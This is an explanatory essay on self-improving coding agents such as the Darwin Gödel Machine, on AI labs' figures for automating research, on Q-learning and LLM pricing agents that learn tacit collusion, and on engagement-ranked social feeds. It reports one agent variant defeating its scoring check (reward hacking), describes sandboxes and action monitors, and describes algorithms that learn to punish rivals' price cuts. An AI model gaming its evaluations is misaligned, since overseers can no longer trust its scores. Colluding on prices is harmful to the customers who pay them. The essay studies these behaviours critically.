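An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks. The rule therefore favours good agents but shifts away from them as they produce more children, and it never gives an agent with room to improve a weight of zero. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their own parents, which a system that kept only improvements would have discarded.

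Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench has real problems from open-source Python projects, with tests that check whether the agent's fix works. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. For comparison, they ran versions with one part of the system removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
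|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores come from subsets of the tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2 per cent of the tasks and the best agent solved 30.7 per cent. The starting agent's score was almost the same as on the subset, but the best agent's was 7 points lower, probably because the top score among many agents on a small set of tasks is partly due to luck.

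In one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the starting agent made every change, so the agents got better at coding but the agent improving them did not. This version still reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench, so 19 of the full system's 30 points of improvement did not require any agent to become better at improving agents. The other 11 points are evidence of recursive improvement. So is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51 per cent in the full system and 33 per cent in this version. However, the full run cost more than twice as much, so the comparison is not quite like for like.

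Programmers would find the improvements familiar. The agents learned to view a file by line numbers and replace a single passage instead of the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them. The best SWE-bench agent checked its own answer, and tried again if it had changed nothing or had edited only the test files. The system had roughly caught up with open-source agents designed by people, such as OpenHands, which used the same Claude model and scored 51 per cent on the same 200 tasks.

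Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over to other models. When the researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet inside the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, against 19 per cent inside the starting agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point each. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs of generality, but the Polyglot agent's changes look more like remedies for o3-mini's particular weaknesses.

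SWE-bench has since lost much of its standing. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had checked for unsolvable tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from this version that models often failed, and found that at least 59 per cent of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These faults make the 50 per cent score hard to interpret as a level of skill. They affect the comparisons in the table less, since every version of the system was tested on the same benchmark with the same underlying model.

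### What the agents could not change

The Darwin Gödel Machine used only one of the four places where a system can keep what it learns, its program code. The researchers froze the language model's weights, so the system improves only the code around a model of fixed ability. The agents also could not change the benchmark or the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, and o1 did the diagnosing throughout. Zhang and colleagues left the model's training scripts alone because training is so expensive, but they suggest that later agents might rewrite them. The system also depends on their stated assumption that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is better at modifying itself.

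When a system is scored on a fixed test, it may improve its score by cheating. The model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so an agent might have ended up with the answers written into its code. The researchers checked the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. However, one variant did raise its score by defeating the check used to score it. This is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score but produces an unwanted result. The better editing tools were different because, although unforeseen, they served the goal the researchers had set.

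Reward hacking is more worrying here than in the headline program, because each new agent inherits its parent's code. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a loop could amplify a fault over many generations if the benchmark misses it. They ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, and put a time limit on each run. The archive also records each agent's parent and what changed at each step, so a person can trace bad behavior to the change that introduced it.

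Researchers have since tried to improve the fixed parts, or make them modifiable, one at a time. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places next in the line, judges an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants, because a mediocre coder may have excellent descendants. In Group-Evolving Agents, covered in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), two parent agents pool their records before either makes changes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) criticizes earlier systems for basing each change on one agent's attempt at one task. Its agents compare how several of them handled the same task, which makes it easier to tell which habit made the difference.

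Two other systems from 2026 target the improvement process. Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify agents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that Dream-RSI leaves the coding agent unchanged and improves how it explores, using simulations built from its past discoveries.

### The laboratories' own figures

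Companies that develop language models use their current models to develop the next ones. They do this on a far larger scale than any of these experiments, with people involved throughout. Nearly all the published figures on this work come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines rather than their value. Outsiders can't easily check such numbers. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

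Anthropic also tests its models on research tasks. In one recurring test, Claude must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

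Both tasks have a score to raise, which suits a machine that can try thousands of things. Choosing what to work on is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and its best of April 2026 beat it 64 per cent of the time. Because the company had picked moments when the human choice was poor, and another copy of Claude did the judging, the increase is more informative than either percentage.

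Staff opinion points the same way but is even weaker evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as with none. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, had raised a similar doubt about an earlier Anthropic risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cited research showing how difficult it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

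In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at this level or above, and none was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages. Epoch AI did not take the measurements, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

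OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but over the previous six months people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. These are the company's own measurements, and an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI calls them preliminary and warns that code and experiments are easy to count but hard to relate to progress. For example, its researchers ran more experiments per person in 2026, but they also had much more computing power.

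Words such as "intern" and "leads" describe software as a junior colleague, and the companies have begun to manage it a little like one. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time. A monitor screened each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. People still set the research priorities at both companies.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

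The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later defined the term more narrowly, requiring a system to increase its capacity to improve and not only its performance at some task. AlphaGo Zero's self-play would not qualify, because it made the system superhuman at Go but no better at designing Go programs.

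Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement does not require one AI rewriting itself. Agents, people, automatic tests and data centres could form the loop together, as long as each cycle's gains add to the capacity for the next. Under either definition, a rising share of AI-written code is poor evidence of recursive improvement by itself, because it measures how much of the work AI does, not whether each round makes the next one easier.

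*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a network of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. In a simplified example with invented numbers, AI that is 10 per cent better raises research output by 5 per cent, an elasticity of 0.5. The extra research then makes AI 4 per cent better, an elasticity of 0.8. The product is 0.4, so the original gain of 10 per cent leads to a further 4 per cent, then 1.6, and the gains shrink towards zero after adding up to about 17 per cent. If the product were 1.2, the further gains would be 12 per cent, then 14.4, and would keep growing.

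Their calculation, which they call back-of-the-envelope, suggests that the real loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. Cunningham works at METR and none of the other authors lists an AI developer as an employer, which makes this the most independent estimate discussed here. The result does not rule out rapid progress, because AI can also improve very fast through human work and money from outside the loop.

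There are two main reasons to expect the loop to stay weak for a while. The first is bottlenecks. If agents did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only ten times faster. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and names computing power as another limit. The second reason is that AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without improving much at anything else, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues include in their model. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved only at coding, the one thing its benchmarks measured.

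Anthropic answers the first point by arguing that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents are now good at. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work. That seems right, but a researcher who directs ten times as many experiments also has ten times as many results to judge. METR's reviewers warn that, despite these bottlenecks, AI could speed up AI research substantially well before it automates all of it.

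*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI announced its research intern. OpenAI's figures show that slowing down is difficult partly because researchers can switch to other models. In August, the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the training runs it analysed fell by 59 per cent, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of that drop by moving work to other models.

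## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

A program that sets prices affects outsiders as soon as it is used, because customers pay those prices and competitors respond to them. By 2015, over a third of the vendors in a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Older pricing software follows rules that people wrote, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival. Newer software can use reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward.

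Unlike opponents in a zero-sum game such as Go, two competing sellers can both earn more if both raise their prices, and their customers pay for it. Economists call high prices tacit collusion only when sellers have no agreement but each keeps its prices up because it expects the others to punish a cut. Calvano and colleagues asked whether simple learning programs would arrive at this arrangement by themselves.

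### How Q-learning works

The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in, called a state, and a column for each action it can take. The number in each cell, Q, estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. The program multiplies rewards by a discount factor, δ, for each period of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

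The numbers start out as rough guesses. After each action the program updates one cell:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, π is the reward just earned, and s′ is the state that follows. The last term uses the highest number in the row for s′. The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the new result gets relative to the old estimate.

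Suppose that α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and both sellers have been charging high prices. In that state, one seller's program has 6.00 in its cell for charging a high price again. The program charges that price, earns 0.34, and moves to a state whose highest cell value is 6.20. The bracket comes to 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.23, so the value in the first cell rises to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.23, or about 6.03.

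Suppose the program undercuts its rival instead and earns 0.41. If the rival tends to answer a low price with another low price, the best cell in the next state might hold only 5.90. The bracket is then 0.41 + 0.95 × 5.90, or about 6.02. The price cut earned more immediately, but over many visits its estimate will settle below that of the high price. The program can therefore end up keeping its price high even though it contains no rule about rivals.

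In each period, the programs either chose a price at random, to explore, or chose the price with the highest Q. The chance of a random choice in period t was e^(−βt), with β at 0.000004 in the main version, so it fell to 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million.

### A market with two sellers

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. Both set their prices at the same moment in each period. Customers respond according to the logit model, which economists often use to study real industries:

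q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / (e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1)

Here q₁ is the first seller's share of all potential customers, and p₁ and p₂ are the two sellers' prices. Both products have quality a = 2. The parameter μ, set to 0.25, reflects how much customers care about differences other than price. The 1 at the end represents the option of buying neither product. The first seller's profit is its margin times its share, (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

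These numbers are enough to work out what the sellers would earn in different situations.

| Situation | Prices | Share of customers | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sets its best price given the other's | 1.47 and 1.47 | 47% and 47% | 0.223 and 0.223 |
| One owner sets both prices | 1.92 and 1.92 | 36% and 36% | 0.337 and 0.337 |
| One seller undercuts the other | 1.66 and 1.92 | 62% and 22% | 0.41 and 0.20 |

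The first row shows the competitive outcome, a Nash equilibrium of a single period. The second shows the joint monopoly, where each seller earns about 50% more than in the first and over a quarter of potential customers buy nothing.

The third row shows why high prices tend to collapse. A seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 gains about 0.07 in each period that the other seller leaves its price unchanged. But if the cut leads to even one period of competitive prices, the seller loses about 0.11 in that period, more than it gains in one period of undercutting. High prices can therefore last if each seller responds to the other's cuts and gives enough weight to future profits.

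To respond to a price cut, a program needs a record of it. In this experiment, the state was the pair of prices from the previous period. Each program could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each table therefore covered 15 × 15 = 225 states and had 3,375 cells, one for each combination of state and price.

To compare results, Calvano and colleagues used an index they call the profit gain:

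Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

π̄ is the average profit once the programs have settled, and π_N and π_M are the competitive and monopoly profits. An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect joint monopoly. At an index of 0.85, for example, each seller earns 0.223 + 0.85 × (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.320 per period.

### What the programs learned

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. A session ended once both programs' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. They combined 100 learning rates with 100 exploration rates, and the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent for every combination. The gain was 85 per cent in the main version, 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. Random swings in demand reduced it only moderately. It fell below 60 per cent when another seller kept entering and leaving the market.

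The researchers tested directly for punishment, because high profits alone are not evidence of it. After two programs had settled on their strategies, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let it return to its learned strategy and watched both.

In many sessions both programs had settled at a price of 1.78. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own in the next period by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the cut. The program that had made the cut also charged a low price in that period, though its rival's last price had been high. Both then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases returned to the old level after five to seven periods. The cut lowered the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

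When the researchers imposed a small price cut, both programs then went below the imposed price before raising their prices again. This was the most revealing result, because a system that was simply returning to its earlier prices after a disturbance would not be expected to move further away from them first.

The punishment was also temporary. The algorithms never learned the "grim trigger" strategy often assumed in economic theory, in which one price cut ends cooperation for good. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to random choices during training, which repeatedly disrupted high prices, so only strategies that could restore those prices were profitable in the long run.

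The researchers had not programmed any of this behavior. They supplied a list of prices, a reward equal to the seller's own profit, and the update rule. The programs had no information about demand, no instruction to cooperate, and no way to exchange messages. Each recorded only the prices both had charged, which sellers on Amazon can look up with a simple query. The rival's last price was part of the state, but the program did not represent the rival as a competitor. In the table, states with a recent low price had their highest Q at another low price, which produced the behavior economists call punishment.

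The programs earned more profit, as any company using them would want, but by a means their designers had not foreseen. The harm fell on customers, whose interests were not part of the reward. Each program's best choice also depended on how the other would react, which resembles the double contingency Teubner described, except that neither program attributed anything to the other.

### Punishment or failed learning?

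A program may also charge high prices because it has never learned that a lower price earns more. If it stops exploring too early, its table can hold poor estimates for low prices that it hardly tried. Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning programs restricted their output, which keeps prices up, and did so even more when they had no memory and placed no value on the future. Punishment can't explain that result, because such programs can't remember a price cut or be deterred by what follows it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also shows that Q-learning with limited experimentation can settle on stable high prices that may or may not be an equilibrium.

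Whether to intervene depends partly on why prices are high. If the algorithms have learned poorly, a company with better software can profit by undercutting its rival, so the problem may correct itself. But if the algorithms keep prices high by punishing price cuts, undercutting is unprofitable even with better software.

Calvano and colleagues had checked for poor learning in several ways. They calculated the best possible reply to each program's final strategy. In about half of the sessions in the main version, both programs were already using that reply. On average, a program earned only 0.2 per cent less than it could have. Harsher punishment also went with higher profits across the different settings (correlation 0.76).

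They then tested the programs without the conditions that punishment needs, which are memory and enough concern for future profits. Programs without memory made only modest gains. As the researchers lowered δ, the weight given to future profits, the profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, and the coarse list of prices could account for most of what remained. When they lowered δ still further, the gain rose slightly, contrary to theory. They suspect that a lower δ also made the programs learn less well. Failed learning therefore probably raised prices a little here too, but by far too little to explain a gain of 85 per cent.

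Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) covers recent findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

### Long training and unfamiliar rivals

The programs learned slowly. With settings in the middle of the range, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. That would take about eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if they changed them once a day.

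Calvano and colleagues offer several replies. Profits started to rise long before the programs had settled. Financial markets can go through millions of trades in days or hours, though the model would need changes to fit them. More advanced methods update many cells at once and should learn faster. Companies can train a program in a simulation before they use it, and a whole session took only a few seconds of computing time.

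Training in advance helps only if what a program learns with one rival works with another. DORA, the Diplomacy program, did badly among copies from a different training run. The pricing programs also did worse with unfamiliar partners. When the researchers paired programs that had each settled into a pricing pattern with a different partner, the average profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, so most of the coordination had depended on the particular partner. Even identical programs had reached different arrangements in different sessions. Both sellers charged the same constant price in little more than a quarter of the sessions, and the rest ended with unequal prices, repeating cycles or both.

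Unlike DORA, these programs could keep learning with their new partners. They settled again in less than a tenth of the original time, with a somewhat smaller profit gain than before. A company that trained its program in advance would therefore lose most of the benefit at first but might then recover it fairly quickly. However, the new partners were still Q-learning programs of the same design. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that programs of the same kind may coordinate more easily, and real competitors may use very different software.

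### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which let economists look for similar effects in a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins. They had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from structural breaks, which are abrupt and lasting changes in, for example, how often a station changed its price or how quickly it reacted to a rival. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available. This makes the inference plausible for the market as a whole, though the method can still misclassify a particular station.

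Stations also choose whether to adopt the software. If those with growing margins were more likely to adopt it, margins and adoption would rise together even if the software had no effect. The economists therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. This method, called instrumental variables, isolates the part of adoption that came from headquarters rather than from conditions at the station. It works only if the headquarters' decision had no effect on a station's margins except through the software.

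Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In local markets with two stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if both stations adopted the software. This pattern is the strongest part of the evidence, because software that simply predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no rivals and single adopters whose rival did not use it. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, conclude more cautiously that adoption may have softened competition.

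The study can't show how the software did this, because the economists could see prices but not code, and could not make a station cut its price and watch the response. Two stations might have bought the same product from the same supplier. A program with a fixed rule to match any price cut within minutes would also remove most of the reason for cutting, without learning anything. So the German evidence supports the claim that pricing software can reduce competition, but it is much weaker evidence that programs taught themselves to collude.

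### Language models as sellers

Language models can set sensible prices without 850,000 periods of practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes experiments in which agents built on models such as GPT-4 competed in a simulated market similar to Calvano and colleagues'. In each of 300 periods, an agent received its instructions, the recent prices and profits, and its own notes from earlier periods. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

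Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. They were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents' written plans also included concerns about starting a price war, and the researchers found evidence that these concerns helped keep prices up. However, a language model's stated reasons do not always match what produced its answer.

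These agents learned differently from the Q-learning programs. Their weights did not change during the experiment, so whatever they learned from the market went into their notes. Much of their behaviour may also have come from their training text, which presumably includes much human writing about price wars. That answers the objection about learning time, but it makes the result less surprising than that of the Q-learning programs, which had no human examples to draw on.

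Later research has examined other kinds of market. *Institutional AI* (2026) replicates a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several goods. The agents had lasting memory but could not communicate directly, and they still divided the market, with each firm specialising in some of the goods. The paper also describes work by Affonso (2026) on what he calls vertical tacit collusion, in which an online platform and its sellers separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of the language models that shop for consumers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets whose sellers run different language models, a case that Calvano and colleagues left for future research.

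All of these experiments used simulated markets, where the researchers decided what the agents could see and how customers responded. Together they are good evidence that algorithmic collusion does not depend on one slow learning method, but they do not show how often it happens in real markets.

### What competition law can reach

Competition law usually prohibits collusion only when there is an agreement between persons. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on the subject, covers competitors who act together but not those who merely arrive at the same price. Two petrol station owners who watch each other's signs and keep their prices high do not break the law, as long as each decides alone. According to Calvano and colleagues, this leniency rests partly on the belief that tacit collusion of this kind is extremely difficult for people. Their results give some reason to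 doubt that it is as difficult for programs.

So far, American enforcement has concentrated on software that competitors share. In the best-known case, software allegedly carried out an agreement between people. The Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas-based company whose software recommends rents to landlords, in 2024. In the government's account, which Common Dreams quotes, competing landlords agreed to give RealPage confidential data on their rents and lease terms, and RealPage used the data to train and run the software that advised them all.

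RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025, accepting a monitor for three years and limits on its use of non-public data (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*, 2025). The company must stop using competitors' confidential information to calculate rents and stop training its models on active leases (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). According to the Department of Justice, RealPage also may not survey landlords for such data or help them discuss pricing strategies. Critics quoted by Common Dreams called the settlement a sham because landlords can also fix prices with public data.

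Private lawsuits over hotel prices have depended on the same distinction. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. The court noted that its analysis might change if the software company had passed one hotel's confidential data to another. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (July 2026), a different appeals court revived a claim against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. These hotels had allegedly fed current, non-public data into common software and accepted about 90 per cent of its recommendations, according to Kelley Drye's *McDonald’s AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the ruling as the first federal appeals decision to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss.

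The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus forming that courts will probably let a case proceed if competitors pooled sensitive data for an algorithm that recommends prices, but dismiss it if they only used the same product. Customers have since brought similar claims against McDonald's, which denies them, and against fuel retailers including BP and Marathon. A Justice Department official has warned that criminal charges are possible when competitors share a pricing tool and understand that it will use their confidential data to set each other's prices.

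California has tried to make such cases easier to bring. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), which became law that October, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone else into adopting the price it recommends. An earlier draft would have banned algorithms that rely on non-public competitor data even without a conspiracy, but legislators dropped that rule (Morgan Lewis, 2025).

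AB 325 also changes what a complaint under the state's competition law must contain. A plaintiff now has to allege only facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and need not rule out the possibility that each company acted independently. Morgan Lewis says federal courts generally require plaintiffs to rule that out. The California rule could help a plaintiff who suspects collusion but has not yet seen the software. The plaintiff still has to prove the conspiracy at trial.

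New York's law, published by the State Senate as *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), covers only housing but goes further there. It took effect in December 2025 and applies to software with a "coordinating function", meaning software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who follows such recommendations knowingly or with reckless disregard is treated as having made an unlawful agreement, so a plaintiff does not have to prove the agreement separately. RealPage has challenged the law in federal court, arguing that it bans advice and so violates the First Amendment. In February 2026 the company was opposing the state's request to dismiss the case, Law360 reported.

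Two sellers who have never spoken might each use their own Q-learning program, with no data except the other's public prices. They share no software supplier, and no person has agreed to anything. A court would have to find the agreement in the programs themselves and then decide whose intention they carried out, a question that also arises when programs make contracts. AB 325 does not cover this case, because each program has only one user. Paul, Weiss quotes a statement about the bill that companies with their own pricing tools "remain unaffected". If both sellers bought the same learning program, it might count as a common pricing algorithm, but a plaintiff would still need to show conspiracy or coercion.

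New York's statute might reach beyond its main target, because its definition does not require the data to be confidential or the software to be shared. Read literally, it could cover a landlord's own program that collects rents from two competitors' public advertisements and recommends a rent. Another bill, the New York Legislature's *New York Preventing the Algorithmic Facilitation of Rental Housing Cartels Act*, addresses the problem more directly by defining "consciously parallel pricing coordination" as a tacit agreement between owners. Both texts concern rental housing, so they would not help the customers of hotels, petrol stations or online shops.

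Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. Forcing a price cut in the simulation would show whether the program punishes rivals for undercutting it. The test could settle that question better than any search through e-mails. To act on the result, an authority would still need a rule that makes the company responsible for its program's strategy even when no employee had dealt with a competitor.

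## Social media feeds that learn from users' reactions and affect politics

A social media feed is the list of posts a person sees on opening a service such as Facebook or X (Twitter until July 2023). The simplest kind shows the newest posts from the accounts that person follows. Most large services now use a ranking system by default, which selects and orders posts for each user and learns from what users do with them. Researchers have tested feeds by switching off the ranking for some users or moving certain posts up and down, then asking people about politics. Economists used a similar method to learn how pricing programs behave, forcing one of them to cut its price.

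### How a feed learns

The system first predicts how a user will react to each available post. Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) gives the example of Juan, who often comments on his friend Saanvi's posts and so will probably like a video she has just posted of herself running. He is less likely to like another friend's dog photo if he has mostly engaged with videos. Real systems predict several reactions to each post. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

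Engineers decide how many points each reaction is worth. The system multiplies each probability by its points, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. (Engineers usually call these points weights too, but people set them, not training.)

Suppose a feed counts only likes, worth 1 point each, and emoji reactions such as "love" or "angry". It has two posts to order:

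| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji | Total if an emoji is worth 1 | Total if an emoji is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a park clean-up | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Attack on a political party | 5% | 3% | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The attack post ranks above the photo once an emoji is worth more than 2.5 points, with no change in the posts, the users or the predictions.

The system then records what users did, and training adjusts the network to make its next predictions more accurate. If the attack drew more emojis than expected, similar posts will get higher predictions. This learning continues while the public uses the system. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, says that the models and their input signals "change frequently as the system learns and improves over time". The results of a test done in spring may therefore no longer describe the feed by autumn.

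The ranking also affects the data from which the system learns. The system gets plenty of evidence about posts it ranks high and very little about posts it ranks low. Users follow accounts they find in the feed, and then see more posts from those accounts. Authors notice which posts reach people and write more like them. Fourcade and Johns describe this as people and machines learning from each other. Milli and colleagues point out that the ranking can change even a purely chronological feed, because it influences what authors write and which accounts users follow.

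Users' reactions, like the time they spend on a page, are an uncertain guide to what they want, because a furious comment can count as much as a delighted one. Users' approval is a similarly uncertain guide for chatbots trained on it, such as GPT-4o.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would give priority to posts that started conversations and "meaningful interactions between people", and that users would see less from businesses, brands and the media. Mosseri, then head of News Feed, presented this in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) as a return to the company's original purpose of connecting friends and family. HotHardware's *Facebook Rethinks News Feed To Prioritize Interactions With Friends And Family* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected some measures of engagement to fall but thought the time people spent on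 Facebook would be more valuable. If he meant this, Facebook was aiming for something other than more clicks.

No one can directly measure whether an exchange between two people is meaningful, so Facebook's ranking system counted signs of it. Internal documents that became public in 2021 showed that, from 2017, the system treated an emoji reaction as worth five likes (Merril and Oremus, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, *Washington Post*, 2021). While the company was still preparing the change, an employee asked whether it would lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". The same employee worried that it might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that posts likely to attract these reactions did turn out to be more likely to contain misinformation,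 spam or clickbait.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the *Post*'s headline singled out anger, although the extra points applied to all five new emojis. The Cato Institute noted that users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and that Facebook later cut the value of "angry" to zero. It also defended the original idea, since choosing a less common emoji suggests stronger interest than a routine like. Facebook clearly did not set out to reward anger, but the five points still helped posts that drew mostly angry reactions. Because the ranking compares individual posts, "love" reactions to other posts did not cancel this effect.

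The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2021, also from internal documents, that political parties in Europe had complained to Facebook about the 2018 change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

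His reply answers a much bigger accusation than the parties made. They said they had changed their own messages, and they were in a good position to know why. But they also had a reason to blame someone else for their tone, and an estimate from one party's staff is less reliable than a count of its posts.

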